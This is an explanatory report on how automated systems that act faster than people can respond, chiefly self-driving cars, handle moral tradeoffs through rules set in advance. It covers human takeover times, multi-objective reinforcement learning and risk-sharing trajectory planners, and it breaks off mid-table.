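# Moral tradeoffs in automated systems that act too fast to consult a person

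## Why some moral choices cannot wait for a person

Some automated systems have to give up part of one thing people value to protect another, in less time than a person needs to understand the choice. Self-driving cars, some trading programs, the software that defends computer networks, and certain weapons all do this. Because nobody can approve each action in time, those who build, regulate and use these systems have looked for other ways to keep humans in control of the moral part of the decision. These include rules fixed beforehand, conditions under which the system stops to consult a person, automatic halts, and supervisors who can step in.

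A self-driving car might be overtaking a cyclist at 50 kilometres an hour when an oncoming van drifts over the centre line. Giving the cyclist more room would bring the passenger closer to the van, and braking would lower the risk to both people without removing it. At that speed the car covers about 14 metres in a second, and it might have only a second to respond. The planning software will select a path in that time, and every path, including straight on, divides the risk between the cyclist and the passenger.

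The cyclist's safety and the passenger's safety are two *objectives*, things the system should achieve or protect, each with its own score. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, list the objectives of an ordinary self-driving car as travel time, energy use, and expected harm to the occupants, to other people, to animals and to property. A *tradeoff* arises where improving the score on one objective worsens the score on another. A *policy* is a complete rule for what the system does in each situation it may meet. The car's policy determines its path in that second and how risk is split between the cyclist and the passenger, whether or not anybody thought of it as splitting risk.

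*Live consultation* means showing a person the options and their tradeoffs, then waiting for their choice before acting. *Advance selection* means having a person choose the policy, the permitted actions, or the weights (numbers for how much each objective counts) before the situation arises. Engineers and soldiers also use the terms *human in the loop*, where the system does not act until a person approves, and *human on the loop*, where it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) takes its definitions from the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls on-the-loop weapons "operator-supervised". Once active, these weapons can select and engage targets with no further input, but an operator can override them.

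In live consultation, the machine does what it is good at, working out which actions are possible and the downsides of each, and a person makes the value judgement and can then answer for it. Vamplew and colleagues add that the engineers who build a self-driving car are mostly neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not bear the responsibility for its use, so others should choose between objectives after the system clearly explains the tradeoffs. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, call for something similar, which they name meaningful human control. They say people should understand the system's decisions, be able to intervene, and remain traceably responsible.

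Liu and Xu also want humans to make the final decision in every high-risk operation, yet they write in the same chapter that autonomous systems act faster than humans react. These positions are hard to reconcile in a moving car, but their own example suggests a way to do it. They argue that society should agree on whether a car puts its passenger or a pedestrian first in a crash. Society cannot reach that agreement during the crash, so the choice has to be made beforehand, which makes the example a case of advance selection.

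### The timing test

Whether live consultation is possible at all comes down to an inequality. A person has to notice that there is a question, understand it, decide, and get the answer back to the machine. All of this has to fit inside the *deadline*, the time left before an option disappears or the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < deadline

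Options can have different deadlines. A car overtaking a cyclist loses the chance to drop back before it loses the chance to swerve, so it has fewer options the longer it waits for a person to answer. Deadlines also limit a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can veto its actions, because a veto can't prevent a collision that has already happened.

Some of the best-measured human response times come from conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. An earlier analysis it cites, covering 520 takeover cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, with individual study means ranging from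 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers were quicker, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. However, the distributions have a long tail, so some drivers need far more time than these means suggest.

Measuring takeover time only to the first touch of the wheel also understates how long a driver needs to understand the situation. Researchers commonly allow drivers seven seconds, and Liang and colleagues cite work in which drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of what was around them. Studies recommend allowing 5 to 15 seconds. These drivers only had to work out where the road went and what was on it. Weighing a cyclist's safety against a passenger's would take additional time. Training can speed up gut reactions, as it does for fighter pilots, but Devitt doubts that it can speed up reflective reasoning in the same way. Devitt grants that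 the split between fast and slow thinking is controversial as a theory of the brain, but the practical point requires only the weaker claim that understanding an unfamiliar conflict takes seconds or more.

A person who is somewhere else has even less time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has remote staff who answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way signal delay as about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. If the car beside the cyclist sent a question, the question and its answer would take 300 to 500 milliseconds to travel. The remote worker would have between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds to notice, understand and decide, which is at best about a quarter of the average takeover time. Other companies gave average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report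 of a US Senate inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. One of them, May Mobility, gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and a round trip at that delay would take the whole second.

The motion planner of the research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025) took 37.54 milliseconds on average to finish a cycle, or about 27 plans a second. *Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2026) puts the cycles of existing planners for single robots at 0.1 to 1 second. Delay in this loop is itself dangerous. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving models with added delay. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the models completed more than 90 percent of routes. Their performance worsened sharply at around 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds they collided on 83 to 100 percent of routes. The shortest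 mean time a study found for a human to take over is 0.69 seconds, more than four times the 150-millisecond delay.

For now, replacing the person with a more capable AI model does not help either. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla that kept moving while they reasoned. The median time from a model's previous call to its next motion command was 4.9 seconds for the fastest, OpenAI's Astra, and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. The car typically travelled about 4 metres between capturing the camera image Astra relied on and accepting the resulting command.

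In financial markets, automated systems often have far too little time to consult a person. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) studied races in which several firms react to the same public signal and try to trade on, or cancel, the same outdated price. Such a race happened about once a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, and most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A quick blink takes a tenth of a second, as long as ten thousand 10-microsecond races. The data come from the autumn of 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. More recent papers report similarly short times. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) puts the decision time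 of fast trading systems at a few microseconds and the round trip to the exchange at about 29 microseconds. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds gaps between transactions on the Chicago exchange CME that are as short as the London races, though it leaves open whether racing causes them.

The evidence is thinner for cyber defence. Devitt names cyber countermeasures as a standard example of a system that acts faster than a person could follow, but gives no figure. The deadline presumably varies a great deal with the attack. An intruder may stay quiet for weeks and then copy or encrypt files within minutes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that attackers now use AI tools in real operations, so defenders cannot count on attackers working at human speed.

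### Speed, numbers and lost contact

Consultation also fails for reasons other than a short deadline. These failures are easy to confuse with those caused by a deadline because in both cases the machine acts on its own or stands still. At Waymo, for example, about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. The agents do not watch the cars. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question, and an agent replies with advice that the car's software may reject.

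Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a similar arrangement to Senator Markey. If nobody answers one of its trucks, for whatever reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is a *fallback action*, which a system takes when it has asked for help and received no answer in time. Waymo told the same inquiry that its cars wait "a matter of seconds" on average for advice, and that it did not design the service for avoiding collisions. Even in these slower cases, the car has usually resolved its own question before the agent answers. So even where engineers have built live consultation into the product, they have kept it out of decisions that must be made within a second.

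In December 2025 a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests for confirmation became backlogged. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. A car waiting at a junction doesn't have to act within a second, so an agent could have answered any one of these requests in time. But there were so many that waiting in the queue added to the time needed to consult a person. More agents or fewer requests would have shortened the queue, and Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving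 the cars more information about outages.

In other cases, the system cannot consult a person because the connection is down or too slow, even if there is enough time and a human agent is free. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars then try to reach a safe state, usually by pulling over. A better network and a good fallback action both help.

Devitt divides the problem differently, into many systems at once, fast systems, and slow systems, such as an undersea drone whose supervisor's attention drifts during long uneventful stretches. Slow systems pose a real difficulty, but they give a person too much time. Where speed is the obstacle, extra staff and faster links help very little, because most of the delay is the time a person needs to understand the situation. From here on, this report deals with speed.

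Even when a person can answer in time, the answer may be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### Urgent choices and urgent execution

The car beside the cyclist has one second to steer, but it is less clear that the moral question must also be answered in that second. A committee could decide months in advance how much room a car should leave a cyclist, and how much extra risk its passenger should bear to make that room. The committee cannot know where the bicycle and the van will be, but it can write a rule that takes their positions from the car's sensors.

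Road law already settles some moral tradeoffs in advance. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) points out that when authorities set an urban speed limit or a rule about safe distances, they implicitly weigh acceptable risk against the flow of traffic for everyone. The planning software in the paper makes this weighing explicit with a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this risk limit and staying behind is possible, the car stays behind. The software compares paths on the road in a fraction of a second, using a risk limit set beforehand. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit's value open because they want a social consensus to set it.

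People can even examine the tradeoff between the car's risk and everyone else's beforehand. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran 683 simulated traffic scenes with a planner that could count risk from the car's own point of view or from that of every road user. Counting everyone's risk raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and cut the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, so the numbers may not carry over to a real street. Still, a person would want this kind of information before deciding how much extra risk a passenger should bear to protect a cyclist, and there is time to study it before the car is on the road. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that the balancing now falls mainly to the car's designer. That concern is about who chooses, and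 it would remain even if the car had time to consult someone.

Geisslinger and colleagues doubt that a human driver would make the choice in the moment, because drivers then act mostly on instinct and do not reason about risk. If so, choosing in advance takes away very little deliberation. Many other moral choices that seem instant can also be made before the moment of action. A trading firm can decide in the morning how large a loss it will accept before its programs stop, and a hospital can decide ahead of time which of its computers it would rather disconnect than leave open to an intruder. Devitt applies the same idea to weapons, with authorisations that commanders work out before deployment, modelled on the directives patients write for a time when they can no longer speak for themselves.

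One rough way to sort the cases is by what arrives late. If only facts arrive late, and people would have ranked the outcomes the same way whenever they were asked, then only carrying out the choice is urgent. Some hard cases belong here too. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues can give less weight to the risk to a road user who caused the danger, and they concede that a pedestrian who steps out carelessly differs from one who is running for their life. A committee could agree on that difference today, but the car cannot tell which pedestrian is in front of it, and a remote agent with half a second probably could not either.

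A system may have to make a moral choice without consulting a person when it discovers, too late to ask, a conflict between values that nobody has ranked. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged goods and lost production. If it has time, the system asks a responsible person or shuts down safely, but it has time for neither if the parrot flies straight into the production line. Even then, the owners could have settled much of the answer in advance. They do not need to foresee a parrot to put human safety above damaged goods, or an animal's life above an hour of output. But they may not have decided whether to save the bird with a sudden stop that puts a worker at slight risk. Vamplew and colleagues propose that the system act, report what it did, and leave the responsible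 people to judge afterwards whether they would have wanted it.

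## Fixing the weights or choosing a policy before the system runs

A committee deciding in advance how cars should pass cyclists needs to know what the cars can do and the drawbacks of each way of driving. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have worked on this most directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximize a single number, the reward. The multi-objective version keeps a separate reward for each objective, so people can still see afterwards how much of one objective a policy gives up for another.

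### Scores, dominance and the Pareto front

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set out the formal model. At each step the system is in a state, such as the positions of the car, the bicycle and the van. It takes an action, such as braking, and a new state follows. The system then receives a reward vector r, a list of d numbers with one entry for each of its d objectives. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value vector is

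V^π = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward vector after the first step, r₂ the one after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, the average over all the random outcomes that could occur while the system follows π. V^π is again a list of d numbers, the scores that people compare.

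Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways, with these invented scores out of ten:

| Policy | What the car does | Cyclist's safety | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Waits behind until there is a very wide gap | 10 | 2 |
| B | Slows down and passes with moderate room | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| C | Squeezes past without slowing | 2 | 10 |

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. B would dominate a policy that scored (5, 5), so nobody who cares about either objective would have a reason to keep that policy. None of A, B and C dominates another, and all three are on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. As long as the committee never considers a higher score on an objective a drawback, it can find a policy it likes best on the front.

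To pick a policy, the committee needs a *utility function* u, which turns a value vector into a single number. The simplest kind is linear: u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are positive and add up to 1. A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best one for every choice of linear weights. In the example, A and C are enough, because B is never the best policy under linear weights. If w is the weight on the cyclist's safety, A scores 2 + 8w, C scores 10 − 8w, and B scores 5.5 whatever w is. A and C tie at 6 when w is one half. A scores higher than C when w is above one half and lower when it is below, so the better of the two always scores at least 6, which is more than B.

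Yet B is a reasonable choice, and other utility functions select it. One ranks each policy by its worse score, which is 5.5 for B and 2 for A and C. Another applies a threshold, and B wins if the committee requires a safety score of at least 5 and then maximises traffic flow. The maximum acceptable risk in the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues works in a similar way to this threshold. On a graph, B sits in a dent below the straight line from A to C, and Vamplew and colleagues note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours policies in such dents. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a three-policy example of the same failure, with two measures of fairness as the objectives. It recommends weighted Tchebycheff scalarisation, which ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can reach every policy on the front whatever its shape.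 If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, B's largest shortfall is 4.5, while A's and C's are 8.

Other utility functions apply when each score is the welfare of one person or group. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe two of these in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. The generalised Gini function sorts the scores from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. Nash social welfare multiplies the scores together and takes a root. Nash social welfare would choose B here, and so would the Gini function if the worse score gets more than about 56 percent of the weight.

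Ranking policies by their worse score, or by the Gini function, assumes that a 2 for traffic flow is as bad as a 2 for safety. Many people would disagree, since a queue of impatient drivers is not obviously as bad as a near miss. Whoever sets the two scales has therefore already partly decided how much each one counts. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) makes a broader version of this point about systems that combine several moral theories. The theories usually share no common scale, so a combined reward depends on the units someone happened to choose, and the Pareto front alone does not determine which policy to deploy.

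A strict ranking of values needs no common scale. If safety always comes first and traffic flow only breaks ties, the car chooses A. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses a multi-objective method that ranks values this way. But the car would still choose A if B's safety score were 9.99, however long the queue behind the bicycle. Few people would rank safety and traffic flow that strictly, and the threshold rule is a more plausible way to give safety priority.

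### The moment at which a person chooses

Hayes and colleagues describe six scenarios for using these methods. In each, the software first learns or plans and later carries out a policy, and some scenarios have a selection phase in between. They differ in when a person provides their preferences, so each can be checked against a deadline of about a second.

| Scenario | When a person's choice comes in | Under a one-second deadline |
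|---|---|---|
| Known utility function | Before learning; the software then learns one policy | Works |
| Unknown utility function | After learning, once somebody can state the utility function | Works if that happens before the drive |
| Decision support | After learning, by picking from a displayed set of policies | Works if the person picks before the drive |
| Interactive decision support | During learning, by ranking sample solutions | Works if learning ends before the drive |
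| Dynamic utility function | Again and again, as preferences change | Works between drives, not during a manoeuvre |
| Review and adjust | After learning, with a review before the policy runs and another of its results | Improves later drives only |

The decision support scenario comes closest to live consultation. The example given is a reservoir that farmers, power companies and lakeside residents want to use for different purposes. Nobody could write down a utility function for all of them, so the software computes a set of good policies and a local council picks one after seeing what each would do. The council can take as long as it needs because the dam doesn't require an immediate decision. A city could choose a policy for its driverless taxis in the same way.

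Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, trained a single neural network to carry out any policy on the Pareto front. A person chooses the policy at the start of each run by telling the network which scores to aim for and within how many steps. In principle, a passenger could do this when getting into the car, or a fleet operator could do it every morning, and either could choose a different policy for a later run without retraining the network. They would still have to choose before an emergency, such as a van crossing the centre line, because there would be no time to do so once it began.

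Some systems learn human preferences while they run. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues describe an agent that watches a user's reaction after each action. When the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what the user wants and switches to another policy from a set it has already learned. This might suit a household robot that vacuums too close to somebody's feet, but a car that relied on a cyclist's reaction would often get the feedback only after the harm was done. A system that asks people about their preferences while it runs has the same problem unless it asks early enough.

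### What the chooser can see

Before the system runs, people can fix the weights, pick one policy from a displayed set, or approve several policies and a rule for switching between them. The chooser gets very different information in each case.

Someone who sets weights has to guess what behaviour they will produce. In the cyclist example, raising the weight on safety from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the car from C to A, and the safety score jumps from 2 to 10. Raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 changes nothing, so safety does not rise in proportion to its weight. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that doubling the reward for electricity in a power plant need not double the output. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) reports that small changes in weights can produce drastically different behaviour once the system is retrained.

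Training can also produce a model whose behaviour doesn't reflect the chosen weights, so somebody has to check. *GDPO* (2026), which studies how to train models on several rewards at once, found that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. It recommends making the easier reward conditional on the harder one, so that behaviour reflects changes in the weights more faithfully.

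Engineers usually work by trial and error. They set the rewards, train the system, watch what it does and adjust the rewards until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this semi-blind, since nobody learns how much better the untried settings would have been. They cite two studies of software that controls a wet clutch, which must engage both quickly and smoothly. The engineers in the first study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The later study compared several utility functions and found policies that performed better than the earlier ones.

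Choosing from a displayed set of options lets people see the outcomes. A committee looking at the table of A, B and C would know that B exists, which it could never discover by adjusting linear weights. It could also see how much delay each extra point of safety adds. Separate scores also help after an accident. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot has only one overall score, it can report that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower, but its owner would learn almost nothing from that. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then judge whether the robot had overestimated the danger to the dog or given too much weight to a tiny risk.

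The displayed set is only useful if people can take it in. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front*, reviewed tools for helping people choose and found that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming. With five, the set may contain hundreds of policies. They add that most of the tools are built for experts, and a city council may not have any experts. One remedy is to show fewer policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) computes small portfolios that contain a nearly optimal policy for each of a wide range of welfare functions, from adding up everyone's welfare to counting only the worst-off person's. A council could then compare a handful of policies and still have one that is nearly the best under each of these moral positions.

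*Objective-Behavior Alignment* points out that two policies with nearly the same scores may act quite differently, for instance by going around an obstacle on opposite sides. It offers an automated way to flag such pairs for a person to inspect. For a car, this suggests the committee should watch simulated drives as well as read the table.

Under the third arrangement, the committee might approve A near schools and B everywhere else. This is probably the easiest kind of choice to debate in public, since anyone can understand the rule. It also meets the deadline, because the car applies the rule by itself. But the results depend on whether the car recognises schools and on how often each condition occurs. If one pass in ten is near a school, the average scores are 5.95 for safety and 5.15 for traffic flow. If half of them are, the scores are 7.75 and 3.75. A set of policies with a switching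 rule is a single policy, so designers can calculate its scores and display them alongside the rest.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose a more ambitious switching system for ethical agents. A guard first blocks any action that breaks a non-negotiable constraint. A router then chooses between a policy trained to show stable virtues, such as honesty, and a policy trained to produce the best outcomes. They present this as a concept and leave open whether a system could switch well between the two. They also want the router to learn when to switch by interacting with other agents. A committee would then have much less reason to favor a switching rule, because no person would have written the rule and it might be hard to read.

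### Averages or single encounters

Suppose the car picks A or C at random, using each for half of its passes. Its average scores are (6, 6). The worse of those averages is 6, so the mixture beats B by that measure. It also dominates B, so B is no longer on the Pareto front if mixing is allowed and only averages count. But on any single pass the car does either A or C, and the worse score is 2 both times. If the committee takes the worse score from each pass and then averages those, the mixture gets 2 and B gets 5.5.

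G is the list of total rewards from one run, which here is one encounter with a cyclist. The value vector V is the average of G over many runs.

Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]

SER averages over runs and then applies the utility function, while ESR applies the utility function to each run and then averages. With a linear utility function the order makes no difference, and equal weights give the mixture 6 either way. So a committee that sets only linear weights has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that it doesn't matter how unevenly the risk falls across encounters.

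Hayes and colleagues advise choosing between SER and ESR by asking how the user experiences the results. A commuter with a relaxed employer can make up for late days with early ones, so a good average is enough. A commuter whose employer fines every late arrival needs each journey to be on time. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about that one outcome. This advice is sensible for a single user, but the car company and the cyclist are in different positions. The company sees averages across the many thousands of cyclists its cars pass, while a cyclist who gets squeezed gains nothing from the wide berth the car gave somebody else. Choosing between SER and ESR is therefore partly a moral choice about whose point of view counts.

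There is a case for using averages, however. Suppose each point below 10 on the safety score stands for one injury in a million passes. B would then injure 4.5 cyclists per million passes and the mixture only 4, because half of the mixture's passes carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 8 in a million. Traffic also flows better under the mixture. If the car chooses at random, every cyclist faces the same risk of 4 in a million before the choice, lower than under B. A cyclist who understood this could reasonably prefer the mixture.

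The objection is that half the cyclists face a risk of 8 in a million for reasons unrelated to them, when the car could have passed everyone at a risk of 4.5 in a million. The same disagreement appears in research on fair allocation. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) explains that *ex-ante* fairness concerns what people can expect before a lottery, while *ex-post* fairness has to hold however the lottery turns out. *Fair Prophets* (2026), which studies irrevocable allocations made one after another, also finds that results differ sharply depending on whether one averages before or after judging fairness. Requiring balance in every case is more demanding than requiring it on average.

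The argument for averages seems fairly strong when the risks are small and the choice is genuinely random. It gets weaker if the tight passes keep falling on the same people, say because the car uses C mainly on the narrow streets of one district, or if the bad outcome becomes more severe or more certain. For a dam, Hayes and colleagues reject any random policy that might empty the reservoir onto the town below, even if its other outcomes are optimal. They also expect patients to object if a system picks their medicine at random.

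*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated workplace to show that the period over which software evaluates exposure can change whom it protects. Three workers with different levels of skill share three jobs that expose them to a toxic substance. A worker's daily dose depends on the job's toxicity and falls with skill, so the most toxic job gives the most skilled worker about 17.5 units a day and the least skilled about 56. The software plans 30-day schedules. When it evaluated each month separately, it rotated the workers and kept everyone's total near the threshold of 400. When it evaluated long-run averages, it kept the two more skilled workers under the threshold and in effect sacrificed the third.

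Mertens and colleagues also tried judging each day by itself, which left people in the jobs that suited their skills. They then multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run utilities together. The software gave the least skilled worker the worst job even more often, although one might expect multiplying to protect everyone. They take this as a sign that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The experiment is a small illustration, with three training runs per method. Each criterion also used a different learning algorithm, which may explain some of the differences. *AETDICE* (2026) found a milder contrast in a simulated taxi service for two groups of passengers. The best policy under SER had higher average returns than the best under ESR, but its returns varied much more between runs.

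Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures is an easy way to get food. An agent trained only to score points killed at least one of them in 95 percent of episodes. Singh and colleagues counted each killing as a violation and trained agents in four ways. The first used linear weights, and the second limited the average number of violations. The third used an ESR utility function that gave almost no credit for points once an episode had more than one killing. The fourth penalised each violation and, in some versions, ended the episode. Judged by average points and average violations, all the methods lay on the same tradeoff curve.

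The agents differed in how often they exceeded the budget in single episodes. Among agents with similar average points, the one trained with ESR exceeded it in 0.4 percent of about 2,400 episodes, the one with a limit on its average in 1.3 percent, and the one trained with weights in 13.8 percent. In a second task, where the violation was cutting too much wood, the ESR agent exceeded the budget in 10 percent of episodes and the agent with the average limit in 55 percent. On the creature task, the ESR agent scored no fewer points than the agent with the average limit.

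The ESR agent's success in keeping to its budget is modest, since it still killed a creature in roughly half of its episodes. The results also come from one game, with three training runs for each setting, but the problem with relying on averages is not limited to that game. A regulator who asks a car company only for its average rate of dangerous passes can't tell a fleet that is always slightly careless from one that is nearly perfect but occasionally terrible. Singh and colleagues accept averages where good runs can make up for a bad one, as with a limit on electricity use, but they argue that good runs can't make up for harm to a living creature.

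### Too many objectives, and missing ones

These methods work best with few objectives. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues report that most of the research considers only two to four, and that most of the algorithms are efficient only for small numbers. Shalom Schwartz's well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values, and the number of objectives could be far larger if every affected person's welfare is a separate one. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis that used seventeen objectives to choose a single tank.

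Computing the policies can take a lot of storage and time. According to Janwani et al. (2026), in *MO-Playground*, one established method stores every policy in its own neural network and may need thousands of networks for three or more objectives. Another took five days on a powerful graphics card to approximate the front for seven. But these demands are shrinking. The single network of Reymond and colleagues removes the need to store each policy separately, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that performance stayed fairly stable as the number of objectives quadrupled, at least when the objectives were simple. The computing also happens before the system is deployed, when there is time for it. A committee's limited ability to compare policies is harder to change, and faster computers only give the committee more policies to compare.

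Leaving an objective out is more dangerous than having too many, because nothing in the calculation shows that it is missing. The cyclist example scores the cyclist's safety and the flow of traffic, but not the passenger's safety. A policy that gave the cyclist plenty of room by steering into the path of the van might score (10, 10). It would dominate A, B and C, and the committee would see it as the only sensible choice.

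Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that the hardest work is deciding, before any optimisation, which objectives apply in a situation, who has the authority to set them, and which of them nobody may trade away. Their examples are mostly about AI assistants. A very helpful answer should not excuse a breach of privacy, but a weighted sum allows this if the answer is helpful enough. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) finds the same weakness in its review of methods for training ethical agents, some of which cannot guarantee that a moral principle will hold when breaking it brings a much larger reward.

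Zhou and colleagues want systems to treat asking for clarification, refusing and handing the question to a person as possible actions. A car with one second left to act can do little of this, so its designers have to set the non-negotiable limits beforehand and decide what should trigger them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some help with the objectives. It gives each human value its own reward and defines the value through comparisons of which behaviour respects it more, though somebody still has to supply the list of values.

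The review-and-adjust scenario is the main safeguard against a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine software that controls a city's traffic and treats pollution as one objective. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the planners add a separate objective for sensitive places and compute the policies again. This safeguard depends on somebody checking the map, preferably before children are exposed to the pollution. A car company can do much of this checking in simulation by looking at how its preferred policy affects everyone in the scene, including people its objectives don't cover.

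## How automated cars share out risk by rules set in advance

Many times a second, an automated car estimates how much risk each possible path would put on each person nearby, then chooses a path using a rule that people set in advance. One of the most fully published examples of such a rule is in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, which sets a limit on acceptable risk.

### Ordinary driving and rare crashes

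Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point out that, unlike in real driving, the deaths in the thought experiment are certain, there are only two options, and nobody knows who caused the danger. They also discuss Davnall's argument that a car facing such a dilemma should simply brake in a straight line, because swerving reduces grip and is always riskier. They reply that this argument fails when the obstacles are at different distances. Even so, a car may drive for years without meeting such a case, and one could reasonably ask why anybody should spend time on how it should weigh risks.

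The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that everyday driving contains the same conflicts. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) takes two examples from his work: a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility, and a left turn across oncoming traffic. Slowing down at the crossing protects pedestrians but delays everyone behind. A car company settles such conflicts for its whole fleet at once, rather than case by case and by feel as human drivers do.

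An automated car divides risk between its passenger and a cyclist even when there is no emergency. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. The car's position in the lane divides the risk on every such journey, even when nothing happens. This seems enough to answer the complaint that such tradeoffs are rare.

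### From collision probability to a chosen path

The planner generates many candidate paths, estimates the risk each path puts on each road user, and sorts the paths into four levels. It then follows the path with the lowest penalty score in the best level available, and repeats the process.

Risk here means the probability p of a collision multiplied by the harm H it would do. For the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user will go, with a bell-shaped spread around the most likely route. For the harm, the planner uses two formulas:

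Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. Δv_A is the sudden change in speed that A would undergo, and the change is larger for the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's change in speed is 15 times the car's. The second formula converts Δv_A into an injury score from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Geisslinger and colleagues fitted its constants to US crash records, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

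Risk changes along a path, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H on the path as the risk, R, for each road user. It then ranks the paths in four groups, from best to worst: those within the maximum acceptable risk, those that exceed it, those that would lead to a collision if driven as planned, and those the car physically cannot follow.

If at least one path is within the limit, the planner adds up three costs (risk, discomfort and lost time) for each path and picks the one with the lowest total. If no path is within the limit, the planner takes the best remaining level and uses only the risk cost until an acceptable path is available again. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone's risk will stay below it.

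Four of the five ethical principles are inside the risk cost, and the limit is the fifth. The version of the formula that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 is:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

| Term | How the planner calculates it | Effect on the choice of path |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk, J_B | Average of R over all road users | Favours the lowest total risk |
| Equality, J_E | Average difference in R between pairs of road users | Favours similar risks for everyone |
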